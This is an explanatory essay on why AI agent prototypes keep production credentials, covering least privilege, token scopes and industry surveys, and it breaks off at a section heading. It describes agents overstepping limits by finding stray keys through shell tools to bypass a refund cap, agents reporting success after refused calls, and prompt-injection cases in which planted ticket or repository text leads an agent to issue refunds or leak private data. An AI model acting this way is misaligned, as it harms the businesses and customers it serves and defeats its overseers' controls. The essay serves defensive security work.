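# Why AI agent prototypes run with production privileges, and how that access carries into deployed systems

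## What access an AI agent holds, and what changes between a demonstration and a deployed system

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, manage calendars, analyse security alerts and release software. This work requires access to other systems, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. A program can access these systems only with a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets it use a set of privileges. A privilege (or permission) is an operation that an identity may perform on a resource, such as deleting a database.

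Developers often build the first version of an agent with a credential for production, the live systems and data that real users depend on, and the same credential may still be in place when the prototype becomes a product. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this habit. People give agents their own logins, and a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a proof-of-concept running. The post draws on public comments and conversations with the industry rather than a count, so it is decent evidence that practitioners recognise the pattern, but not of how common it is.

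An online shop might want a support agent that reads customers' tickets and issues refunds when the shop owes them money. The agent would need access to the helpdesk, which stores the tickets and orders, and to the payment service, which moves the money.

### How a tool call becomes a refund

The language model inside the agent only produces text, and a program around it carries out actions such as issuing a refund. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." For the shop's agent, the sequence is as follows.

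1. The program sends the model a ticket, together with a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it takes. Here one tool looks up an order and another refunds it.
2. The model replies with a structured request that contains the name of a tool and its arguments: refund, order 5512, £40.
3. The program extracts the arguments and calls the payment service, attaching the shop's key.
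4. The payment service checks the key. If the key allows refunds, the money moves and a confirmation comes back.
5. The program adds the confirmation to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The model either requests another tool or writes its final answer, and the loop ends.

(For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers do the running. The shop's tools are of the commoner kind, which run in the shop's own code.)

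In this arrangement, the model receives the refund tool's description and the result of the call, and does not need the key. A developer could write the refund tool to reject anything above £50, but that limit holds only while every route to the payment service runs through that tool. If the agent also has a tool for running shell commands, which is a common addition, and the key is in a configuration file on the same machine, the agent can read the key and call the payment service directly, with no £50 limit. NIST reports that keys and tokens are often stored unprotected in such files and in logs.

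*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's "effective authority" as the full set of operations on resources that the agent can cause the deployment to perform, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. The tools the developer had in mind may account for a small part of that set.

In step 4, the payment service receives a key and a request, without the ticket or the model's reasons. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, points out that possession of a static key is enough for access, and that the receiving system cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised program. The payment service also cannot tell a call that the shop wanted from one that an attacker induced by prompt injection, which means planting text in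 something the agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a ticket might contain a line telling the agent to refund the sender's last ten orders. If the model complies, the payment service receives a valid key and ten well-formed requests.

The shop can put its own check between the model's request and the call. This may be a fixed rule or an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse the action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that four of the five commercial agents it tested used approval prompts at least some of the time. Without such a check, only the credential limits what the agent can do.

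### Whose credential the agent uses

The quickest way to give an agent access is through the developer's own login. The shop's developer set up the payment service, so she is its administrator. The agent only needs to refund some orders, but a key from her account may let it refund any order, export the customer list and change the bank account that receives the shop's takings.

Parkinson and colleagues work through a similar real case, a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call outside tools. If a developer signs in with an older type of personal token that carries full repository access, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the developer can open. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. Acting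 under the developer's name also weakens accountability, because the log lists her as the author of every refund the agent issues. This is NIST's main objection to borrowed logins.

A service account is an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. Suppose the shop already has one for the accounting software that reconciles payments each night, and the developer reuses it for the agent. The agent then holds every privilege the accounting software needed, plus any added since for other programs. A surplus privilege may do little harm in the accounting software's hands. The account may be able to issue refunds, for example, but the software has no code to issue them. Surapani and colleagues contrast a conventional service account, which runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, with an agent, which selects its operations while it runs. The agent may therefore try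 privileges that had gone unused for years.

Shared accounts can also let people get around the limits on their own access. In an article for The Hacker News, the security vendor Wing Security describes a new employee with deliberately limited access who asks a marketing agent why customers are leaving. He gets detailed records that he could not have opened himself, because the system checked the agent's access and not his. Wing sells software for monitoring agents and names no company, so the story is best read as an illustration. The mechanism is sound, though, and applies to the shop, where a junior clerk who isn't allowed to issue refunds could ask the support agent to issue one.

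The remaining option is to give the agent its own identity. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity*, the documentation for one such product, describes a separate identity for each agent, backed by a certificate that lasts 24 hours. Developers cannot create long-lived keys for it. The agent can act on its own authority or on behalf of a particular user, and when it acts for a user, the log records both. The shop could therefore let the agent issue refunds only on behalf of a clerk who is allowed to issue them, and the log would name the clerk and the agent. Microsoft's *Key concepts*, the documentation for a competing product, labels both ordinary user accounts and traditional program accounts "not recommended for AI agents". Both companies have a commercial interest in this approach, but NIST, which has no product to sell, also wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials.

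An agent with its own identity can still have broad access, because someone has to choose its permissions and could give it an administrator's on the first day. But if a team using Google's product deletes an agent and deploys a replacement, even with the same name and code, the replacement gets a new identity and someone must grant the permissions again. A key copied from a prototype's configuration file into a product's keeps working without a new grant.

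### Scope and least privilege

A credential's scope defines which operations it allows and on which resources. A well-scoped credential for the shop's agent would let it read tickets, look up orders and refund an order up to some amount. This depends on the payment service offering a scope that narrow, and some services offer only a key that grants full access.

The standard for judging an agent's access is least privilege, one of eight design principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *CSE 127*, slides for a computer security course). Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves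 fewer programs to audit after a privilege is misused. A program with more privileges than its task needs is over-privileged.

Another principle on the same page, fail-safe defaults, helps explain why prototypes keep permissions they don't need. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, because a mistake in such a rule tends to block something that should be allowed, and people notice quickly. When the rules instead list what to forbid, a mistake tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Similarly, if the shop's agent lacks a permission it needs, the first refund fails in front of everyone, but an unneeded permission to export the customer list produces no symptom. Trial and error therefore leads developers to add missing permissions but not to remove unneeded ones.

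Applying the 1975 wording requires knowing what "the job" is, which is easy for the nightly accounting software but may not be for an agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions an agent will need. The refund agent's needs are relatively easy to predict, but a customer may still write in about a parcel that went to the wrong address. The useful action would then be in the courier's system, which no one put on the list.

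### Demonstration, pilot and deployment

Software teams normally test in staging, a copy of the production system where issuing a refund moves no money. A prototype, built to show that something works, could run entirely in staging. A pilot, which is a trial with real users, and a deployment, which is a system in regular use, both need at least some live access. For the shop, the stages might look like this (the quantities are invented).

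| | Demonstration | Pilot | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Managers or investors, with the developer at the keyboard | A few clerks and the customers they serve | Every customer who writes in |
| Number of runs | About 20, mostly rehearsed | About 500 | About 2,000 a day, mostly unwatched |
| Kind of data | Tickets that the developer picked | Live tickets from a limited group | All live tickets, including hostile ones |
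| Cost of a mistake | Embarrassment in staging, real money with a live key | Some wrong refunds, which a clerk can probably catch | Wrong refunds that repeat until somebody notices |

If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting something outside its task on each ticket, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such attempt in *n* tickets is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 2% for the demonstration, 39% for the pilot and 86% for the first day of deployment. Twenty clean runs in front of the managers are therefore almost no evidence that the agent's access is safe. The rate is probably higher in deployment, where tickets may contain planted instructions that a developer would not include in a demonstration.

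The harm a single bad call can do depends on the agent's credential. With the developer's administrator key, the worst call an agent can make is the same in a demonstration as in deployment, but the demonstration gives it fewer chances to make that call. A key that seemed a reasonable shortcut for an afternoon demonstration can therefore be a poor choice for a system that runs for a year, even if nobody has changed the key.

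### Four explanations and where they part

A team might give the refund agent an administrator's key for several reasons. Managers who want a return on their AI spending may be pressing the team for results, so it uses whichever credential works first. The team may lack time to write narrow permissions, which is slow work, particularly for an agent whose actions nobody can list in advance. Broad access may also be what makes an agent useful, because an agent confined to what its developer foresaw cannot help with the parcel at the wrong address. Or the key may be an ordinary misconfiguration, a fault that organisations have struggled with for decades and that careful deployments avoid.

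These explanations could all be true of one company at once, but they lead to different predictions. If deadline pressure is the cause, access should narrow after the launch, when the team has time to revisit it, without new tools. If the cause is the work of writing permissions, access should narrow once software does that work, even if the deadline stays the same. If agents are valuable because their access is broad, neither change should make much difference. Teams would keep broad access even if narrow permissions took no effort, and agents that lost it would finish fewer tasks. If the cause is misconfiguration, access should vary widely between companies that run similar agents to similar deadlines, and it should be narrower at companies that already managed access well for their staff and older software.

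## The view that pressure to show results is to blame

Suppose the shop's developer has to show the refund agent to her managers on Thursday. A missing permission would stop the refund, and the managers might spend the rest of the meeting discussing whether to continue the project. Nobody in the room would notice forty unnecessary permissions. Any harm from those would fall on someone else, probably the security team or a customer, months later if ever.

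On this view, even a careful developer who understands least privilege could pick the administrator's key, because her managers will judge her on whether the agent issues the refund, not on which key it uses.

An example with invented numbers shows why developers are tempted to use the administrator's key. Suppose the demonstration needs eight permissions, and a developer who writes a narrow scope has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong. The chance that all eight work is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so there is roughly a one in three chance that a refused permission interrupts the demonstration. The administrator's key removes that risk but adds the risk that the agent does something outside its task. In the earlier example, that risk came to about 2% over twenty runs, and most of those attempts would probably be harmless. The developer can also apologise and run the demonstration again if the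 model picks the wrong tool, whereas a call the payment service refuses for lack of permission will fail again on every retry.

A developer can prepare for a scripted demonstration by rehearsing it and adding the missing permissions one by one. But managers ask questions that aren't in the script, and an agent with narrow permissions can't change the delivery address when someone asks whether it can. Rehearsal is also slow if another team has to approve each new permission. In that case the deadline matters only because narrow permissions take so long to get, and it is hard to say whether the deadline or the approval delay is to blame for the broad access.

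### What a successful demonstration proves

If Thursday goes well, the managers may approve a launch with the same key, but a successful demo would tell them less than they think about how reliable the agent is. If an agent completes a task 80% of the time and each run is independent, the chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so a developer with three tries has a 99.2% chance of at least one success to show. The chance that the same agent completes 100 tasks in a row is 0.8¹⁰⁰, about one in five billion. The table gives the same probabilities for better agents, along with the number of failures the shop could expect in a day of 2,000 tickets. All the rates are illustrative.

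| Success rate per run | At least one success in 3 tries | 100 successes in a row | Failures per 2,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.2% | 1 in 5 billion | 400 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 in 38,000 | 200 |
| 99% | Over 99.99% | 37% | 20 |
| 99.9% | Over 99.99% | 90% | 2 |

These four agents look almost the same to the audience. Real demonstrations may be even less informative, because the developer picks the tickets and has usually seen the agent handle them before.

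Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has made this point from experience. In an October 2025 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. More than ten years later, he still did not consider self-driving finished. He described the work in between as a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He guessed that his five years at Tesla had covered two or three nines. He called himself "very unimpressed by demos", particularly those prepared for an audience, and slightly less so by those a visitor can try.

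*Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) records a shorter version from a talk that June: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In several programming languages, "any" is true if at least one item in a list passes a test, and "all" is true only if every item does. These two conditions are the second and third columns of the table.

Karpathy limited the claim to work where failure has serious consequences. He included production software, because a mistake there can leak millions of people's personal data, and excluded casual projects that people build by prompting a model. Patel objected that self-driving teams had spent much of their decade teaching cars to perceive the road, whereas language models start with considerable general understanding. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that understanding came without extra work, and said the models still had many gaps.

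He was talking about reliability, and did not claim that hurried teams hand out broad keys. But unreliability is more dangerous when an agent has broad access. In each of the failures in the last column, the agent does something its developer didn't plan, with whatever access its key allows. A demonstration that hides the failures therefore also hides why the key's access matters.

### When nothing goes wrong

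Once the deadline has passed and the agent is live, the developer has time to replace the key, but she may no longer see why she should. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, summarises an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about how this happens. Rehberger borrows his central idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for what happens when an organisation relaxes a safety rule and no harm follows. The relaxed rule becomes the normal one, and this can go on without trouble for a long time. Willison notes that people have partly blamed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on this.

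Rehberger applies the idea to companies that let a language model's output trigger consequential actions. A model doesn't always follow its instructions, and it is even less reliable when an attacker has planted text for it to read. Most runs go well anyway, so over time companies become less cautious or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger argues that they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

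That may not be a confusion, because clean runs are some evidence of safety. If an agent has handled *n* independent tickets without harm, a harm rate above roughly 3/*n* is unlikely, because at that rate the chance of a clean record would be only about 5%. A clean month at the shop, about 60,000 tickets, would make any rate above one in 20,000 hard to believe, and a team could reasonably take some comfort from that.

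The sum assumes that next month's tickets will resemble last month's. That is reasonable for the agent's ordinary mistakes but not for attacks, because someone who finds a wording that gets the agent to pay out can send it repeatedly. If nobody attacked the agent last month, its clean record is very little evidence of how it would respond to an attack. So I think Rehberger is right about attackers and somewhat too harsh about accidents.

 

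Competition adds to the pressure. In Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report*, the security consultant Chris Hughes describes businesses that feel they must keep up because their competitors already use agents. A company that spends a month narrowing its agent's access launches a month later, and its customers can't see the difference, just as the managers couldn't on Thursday.

Rehberger's argument also complicates the test of whether access narrows after launch, as it should if a deadline was the cause. Months without an incident could plausibly persuade the team that the key is fine, and it would then stay broad long after the deadline. The pressure view therefore fits either result, so neither supports it much. Better evidence would come from the moment when somebody grants the access.

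### Evidence that the pressure exists

Plenty of evidence shows that companies push their staff to use agents, and Amazon is a prominent case. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use of AI coding tools and closely tracked adoption. Amazon was also promoting its own coding agent, Kiro, which it sells by subscription. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes an internal memo that steered engineers towards Kiro and ruled out support for additional outside tools. According to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*, Amazon later let its staff use two rival agents, while a spokesperson said 83% of its engineers were using Kiro.

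However, the target is for how many people use the tools, not what the tools can access. An engineer could meet it every week with an agent that only reads code. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role for a December 2025 outage involving Kiro, and Engadget's account doesn't connect that role to the target.

Surveys suggest the hurry is widespread. Economist Enterprise (2026) surveyed more than 800 business decision-makers, and 90% said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. The survey announcement gives competitive pressure as the reason. Rubrik, which supported the study, sells security software, so it benefits from the alarm. Because nine in ten respondents gave the same answer, it is also little help in explaining why some companies granted broad access and others didn't.

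*1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 technical staff at American firms with at least 250 employees. 1Password sells tools for managing credentials. Among the developers, 65% said their employer expected or encouraged them to use agents, but only 33% said they had a secure way to do it. Forty percent gave agents persistent access, which nobody revokes when the task ends. Atwell does not report the most important comparison, which is whether the developers who felt pushed were the ones who gave agents persistent access.

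### Evidence that it caused a grant

Delinea's survey comes closest to linking the two. The company, which sells access controls, commissioned a poll of 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, all at organisations using or piloting AI. Ninety percent reported pressure on security teams to loosen access controls for AI-driven automation, although only about a fifth called the pressure strong. Fewer than a third said their organisation consistently enforced security requirements when they conflicted with speed. A quarter said it made exceptions case by case, and another quarter said it temporarily switched controls off or granted standing privileges, meaning access that stays on between tasks. Sixty-eight percent agreed that security teams often accept standing access for agents and other software accounts "under operational pressure".

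Unlike the previous figures, these are reports of access that people granted because of pressure. But "operational pressure" may not mean a launch date. In the same survey, 74% said that standing access was necessary to meet uptime expectations, which concern keeping a live system running rather than impressing an audience. Standing access can also be narrow, such as a key that works all year but can only read tickets.

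Delinea also asked respondents to name the single biggest barrier to reducing standing access. Performance or reliability concerns came first, at 25%, and business expectations for speed second, at 18%. Lack of viable alternatives, limitations of tools and dependence on older systems together made up 44%. If pressure were the main reason access stays in place, more respondents should have chosen speed. But a team might grant access to meet a deadline and then keep it for fear of breaking something, and the question about barriers would not capture the deadline.

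*New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026) is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears. Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 260 engineers and leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees. Sixty-four percent said their organisation had deployed agents faster than its teams felt prepared to support, rising to 75% among software developers and engineers. Of the builders who had deployed too fast, 63% had found an agent accessing data or systems they hadn't known about. There is no matching figure for builders who took their time, so we can't tell whether haste made such discoveries more common. Even if it did, these discoveries show only that somebody lost track of an agent's access, not why the agent had it.

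Sekuj gives one comparison that bears on incentives. It found that 63% of builders had discovered unauthorised access by an agent where the engineering team alone was accountable for failures, compared with 39% where engineers and leaders explicitly shared accountability. The pressure view would predict this difference, since leaders who answer for failures have less reason to demand a reckless launch date. However, companies that share accountability may just be better run in general, which would fit the misconfiguration explanation equally well. Monte Carlo's sample is also small once it is divided this way.

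1Password's figures on stored credentials are weak evidence against this view. Among IT and security staff, 26% wrote credentials directly into code or configuration files, compared with 24% of developers, and 27% shared credentials through messaging tools, compared with 20%. If pressure to ship software were the cause, developers should have the higher rates. IT and security staff may just handle more credentials, though, and they have deadlines too. Storing a key badly is also a different mistake from giving it too many permissions. Still, careless handling of credentials is clearly not limited to the people who build demonstrations.

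A first-hand account could show that pressure led to the broad access, which the percentages can't. An engineer might say, for example, that she knew the narrower permissions but used the administrator's key because she had a demonstration on Thursday. Published testimony tends to leave out one of these parts. An IT operations leader told 1Password that an agent had pulled data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad, but wasn't quoted on who granted them or why. Gerald Auger, who heads the security training company Simply Cyber, told Delinea that in his experience controls that a company switches off temporarily "will never be re-enabled". He was describing a general pattern and named no case. The NIST specialists' remark that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a proof-of-concept running comes close, but people also like fast methods when they are under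 no pressure.

The lack of such accounts is only weak evidence against the pressure view, because few engineers would want to publish one. A company could check privately, since cloud platforms can log who granted which permission and when. It could compare the access a team granted in the week before a demonstration or launch with what the team granted for similar work in quiet weeks. If the grants are just as broad in the quiet weeks, the deadline is probably not the reason.

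## The view that narrow permissions take too long to write

On this view, developers leave agents with broad keys because working out what each agent needs takes so long, and they would do so even if nobody were in a hurry. Suppose the shop's developer has a quiet month with no demonstration coming up. She wants to replace the administrator's key with one that allows only what the refund agent needs, but she doesn't know what that is, and finding out may take most of the month.

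For the shop's nightly accounting program, she could find the answer by searching the source code for the few calls it makes to the payment service, which are the same every night. The refund agent's source contains a loop and a list of tools, but it doesn't show which tools the agent will call for a given ticket. The model selects them while the agent runs, and two identical tickets can lead to different calls.

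The list of tools can also change after she has written the permissions. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Booth and colleagues ask whether permissions should update when an agent gains a tool, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. A customer's address and her request to hold a parcel until she is back from holiday may be harmless in two separate systems, but a burglar who had both could work out when the house is empty. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs, and checking them all would take days. NIST still invites comments on its web page for the project behind these questions, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI is short for "Super Intelligence"), so a developer can't yet look up the answers there.

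Predictable software also has broad access, so unpredictability can't be the whole explanation. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that run a fixed series of steps, such as testing and releasing code, and 99.8% of them were over-privileged. Their owners could have listed what the scripts needed. Either they found making the list too tedious, which would support this view, or they accepted the defaults, which looks more like ordinary misconfiguration.

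### The work, step by step

If the developer did the job properly, it would go roughly like this.

1. She lists the agent's tasks, such as refunds for lost parcels, partial refunds and duplicate payments. The clerks can help, but they will remember the common cases better than the rare ones.
2. She maps each task to operations. A refund for a lost parcel might mean reading the ticket, looking up the order and the payment, checking the courier's tracking page, creating the refund and posting a reply. She then looks up the permission for each operation, and the match isn't always one to one. On GitHub, for example, some operations need several permissions and others accept any one of several.
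3. She creates an identity for the agent in the helpdesk, the payment service and the courier's system. Each may have a different administrator.
4. She writes the policy, meaning the rules that give each identity its operations and resources. Three systems probably means three formats.
5. She builds a test copy with realistic data. If every order in staging arrived on time, the agent will never try to refund a lost parcel. Live tickets would be more realistic, but somebody has to disguise the customers' names and addresses first.
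6. She runs the agent on the test tickets.
7. When a system refuses a call, she works out which permission was missing, adds it and runs the agent again.

The administrator's key skips nearly all of this.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat for every system the agent uses. In TechRadar's *Overcoming the biggest blocker to AI production*, the chief executive of Teleport complains that short-lived privileges would need a separate integration for every tool. He has an obvious interest, because Teleport sells software for managing access to infrastructure and the article recommends one system for all identities. The complaint is still fair for a team whose agent uses a dozen tools.

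Step 7 is also harder with an agent than with an ordinary program, which usually stops with an error that names the refused operation. An agent may try another tool, or skip the operation and write a reply that reads as if everything had worked. NIST warns that agents can probe several paths to a goal, and that even under strict limits they may find stray credentials that give them access beyond those limits. The developer therefore has to read the call logs, even for runs that seemed to succeed.

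### How often the first run fails

Suppose a task needs 20 permissions, and the developer has a 5% chance of omitting each one, independently of the others. The chance that her list is complete is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of first runs would be denied a permission they need. To reduce that to 5%, she would have to omit only about one permission in 390.

On average, she has left out only one permission (20 × 0.05), and the delay depends on how long each missing permission takes to add. If she can add them herself in five minutes each, she will usually finish within a quarter of an hour. But if the agent stops at the first refusal, she discovers the gaps one at a time. If the security team then takes two days over each request, she has a 26% chance of waiting at least four days, because she has left out two or more permissions.

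Variety in an agent's tasks adds much more work. The refund agent does one family of tasks, so its list will be nearly complete after a few rounds. A general-purpose assistant may get a new kind of task every week, so its developer has to keep adding permissions. If ten tasks each need 20 permissions, with none shared, the chance that all ten succeed first time is 0.95²⁰⁰, about 1 in 28,500. Real tasks overlap, and omissions cluster (a developer who forgets the courier forgets all the courier's permissions at once), so the real chance would be higher.

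### One GitHub token, three tasks

Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose user signs in with GitHub's older "classic" token. The token's "repo" scope gives access to about 40 tools, but the job needs only two.

GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines "repo" as full access to public and private repositories, including reading and writing code and managing collaborators. The scope also covers some organisation-owned resources, such as team memberships. The README for GitHub's MCP server (GitHub, 2026) lists "repo" as the required scope for both the tool that lists issues and the tool that reads one. A classic token that lets the assistant read issues in a private repository therefore also lets it rewrite the code.

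GitHub has a better option, the fine-grained token, and its *Managing your personal access tokens* explains how to create one. The user picks an expiry date, an owner and the repositories, then chooses among 29 repository permissions, most of which offer read and write access separately. For the summary, the user selects one repository and read access to its issues, which should take a few minutes. Parkinson and colleagues say a token that could only read one repository would have prevented an attack that researchers reported in 2025. In that attack, text planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

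The user's next task is to fix a failing build, which the narrow token doesn't allow because the assistant now has to write code. The task after that may be in a different repository. Each time, the user has to widen the token or create another. An organisation can require an administrator to approve it, and until then the new token can read only public resources. GitHub also limits each user to 50 fine-grained tokens. In Parkinson and colleagues' worked example, a user has 50 repositories and would reach that limit by creating one read-only token for each.

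If one token covered all three tasks, the assistant would have permission to change code even when it was only summarising issues. Parkinson and colleagues make the same point about general-purpose agents overall, saying that a fixed set of permissions large enough for every task will often be too large for each one.

A fine-grained token can't reach several organisations at once, and a user can't use one to contribute to a public repository without being a member. GitHub says it is working on these gaps. For now, a developer whose agent works across two organisations needs two fine-grained tokens or one classic token.

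The narrower token can also disrupt the agent's work. According to a January announcement (GitHub, 2026), the MCP server hides tools that a classic token has no permission to use. With a fine-grained token, it shows every tool, and GitHub refuses the call if the permission is missing. The model may therefore plan to use tools that won't work, and the call may fail only halfway through the task. Users who sign in through GitHub's hosted server can get a request for a further scope when a task needs it, so they don't have to guess in advance, but someone still has to decide whether to approve it.

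### Credentials that come in one size

At least GitHub offers a narrow token. Elsewhere the developer may have no narrow credential to choose, however much time she has.

Code Climate, a company that checks the quality of other companies' code, asks for write access to its customers' GitHub repositories. It says in *Setting GitHub OAuth Permission Levels* that it will never write code to them, but it requests this access because GitHub offers no OAuth scope that only reads code. (OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account on another service.) GitHub's current list of scopes still has no read-only scope for code in private repositories.

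Google Drive has a read-only scope as well as a full one, but according to Unified.to's *Glossary*, both apply to the files in the user's Drive account. Google also has a scope for individual files that the user opens with a program, which works well if the user knows beforehand which files the agent will need.

Plain API keys, the kind a developer pastes into a configuration file, can be even broader. Many give access to everything a service's interface offers. NIST describes such keys in general as unscoped, but some services let customers restrict them.

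| Credential | Operations | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub classic token with "repo" | Read and write | Every repository the user can access |
| GitHub fine-grained token | Chosen one by one | Chosen repositories with one owner |
| Google Drive, full scope | Read, create, change and delete | The user's Drive account |
| Google Drive, read-only scope | Read and download | The user's Drive account |
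| Unrestricted API key | Everything the interface offers | Everything the account can reach |

When a service offers only the last kind, the developer can put her own program between the agent and the service, like the refund tool that rejects anything above £50, and keep the key where the agent can't read it. Software that writes policies automatically wouldn't help her, because the service has no setting for applying them. So even if this view is right, access might stay broad in some places after narrow permissions become quick to write. NIST points to a newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows much more specific grants. In principle, the shop's agent could ask for permission to refund order 5512 up to £40 and nothing else, but only once the payment service supports the standard.

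### Restricting the agent later

A team that can't say in advance what its agent needs might sensibly start with broad access, watch what the agent does and narrow the permissions afterwards. Raghu Nandakumara, vice-president of industry strategy at Illumio, says organisations plan to do this but "that day rarely comes". Illumio sells software that controls which systems on a network can connect to one another, so it gains when companies worry about unrestricted agents. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Nandakumara says agents get broad access because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and because nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful.

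His second reason gets stronger with time. After three months the team knows far more about what the agent uses, but by then clerks and customers depend on it, and wrongly removing a permission does more damage than it would have in the first week. Limiting how long access lasts carries a similar risk. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an agent was using an expired credential and nobody knew. After an outage like that, a team may well prefer keys that never expire.

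The agent's log can also omit permissions that the agent will later need. If one ticket in 1,000 needs a particular permission, a pilot of 500 tickets has only a 39% chance of including such a ticket, so a policy written from the pilot's log would probably leave that permission out. At 2,000 tickets a day, there would then be an 86% chance of at least one refusal on the first day of deployment. This needn't matter much for the shop if the agent passes refused tickets to a clerk, who would get about two extra tickets a day. A missing permission is a bigger problem for an agent that works overnight with no clerk to take over.

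Alongside Nandakumara's remarks, Help Net Security reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when respondents named their two main controls, only about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, which ranked last. This could mean that such definitions are hard to write, but it could also mean that people trust the instructions built into the model, which ranked near the top.

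Nandakumara's own advice makes the work sound easier. He tells companies to write down the three or four things an agent needs to do and limit it to those, starting with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would harm them most. He argues that one boundary this quarter is better than a perfect policy next year. If he is right, exact permissions are hard to write, but a rough limit is quick. The shop's developer may need weeks to find every permission for every kind of refund, but she can see in a minute that the agent has no reason to change the shop's bank account. The time it takes to write narrow permissions can explain why an agent has ten more than it needs, but it doesn't explain well why an agent has an administrator's key.

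Jason Meller, vice-president of product at 1Password, thinks that asking people to take more care won't work, even when the request is reasonable. He told Help Net Security that security products have tried to slow people down for two decades, and that people have refused throughout. He concludes that "the secure thing has to become the easy thing". 1Password manages credentials and is building a tool that issues them to agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. NIST reports broad agreement on a similar point about consumer agents, which is that people will keep sharing their logins unless the secure path is also the easy one.

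The article places Meller's remark among figures on developers who write credentials into their code, which is a storage problem. A tool that stores keys safely and issues them quickly can still issue an administrator's key. To make narrow access easy, someone has to choose the permissions for developers. GitHub does a little of this with links that open its token form with the permissions already filled in, including one for reading a repository's contents. A team could write such a link once and let every developer use it. This works for jobs that many people share, but much less well for new tasks.

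### Starting with read-only access

A team can set a rough limit with little effort by making the agent read-only and adding write permissions when a task needs them. GitHub's MCP server has a single setting that removes every tool that can make changes, even one the user has requested by name. An agent that can only read can't issue a wrong refund or delete a database. Read-only access is often all that an agent needs to answer questions or summarise documents, so the effort of writing permissions is a poor reason to give such an agent write access.

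But GitHub's setting removes tools without changing what the token allows. The server's README suggests keeping the token in an environment variable, where an agent with a shell tool might find it, just as the refund agent might find the shop's payment key. A classic "repo" token would then give the agent full write access. GitHub (2025) also announced an option for loading tools one at a time, so someone who uses only two particular tools no longer has to load 27, but this doesn't change the token's permissions either. To stop the agent from writing with a token it finds, the token itself has to be read-only, and Code Climate's experience shows that a platform may not offer a read-only credential.

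Read access can also do harm by itself. Suppose an attacker sends the shop a ticket telling the agent to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply. The agent needs only read access to the orders and a way to reply, which every support agent has. The shop could limit the agent to the orders of the customer who wrote in, but then the developer is writing narrow permissions again. The term "read-only" also doesn't specify which data the agent can read. GitHub's tools for agent workflows handle writing separately, yet GitHub says a workflow needs additional authentication to read information about an organisation or its users.

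The refund agent needs write access to issue refunds. A read-only trial would show the developer which lookups the agent makes, and she could have it draft refunds for a clerk to issue. But the agent would never call the payment service's refund operation, so she wouldn't find out whether that call needs a permission she has left out. She could find out with the test copy in step 5, but that is a large part of the work she hoped to avoid by starting read-only.

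## The view that broad access is what makes an agent useful

People who hold this view think the main reason to have an agent is to handle unexpected tasks. They argue that ordinary software can do the tasks a developer lists in advance, and that every limit on an agent stops it from doing some of the others. For example, even with plenty of time and a tool that could write permissions in a second, the shop's developer wouldn't have given the refund agent access to the courier's system, because nobody had yet written in about a parcel at the wrong address.

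### The voice message in Marrakesh

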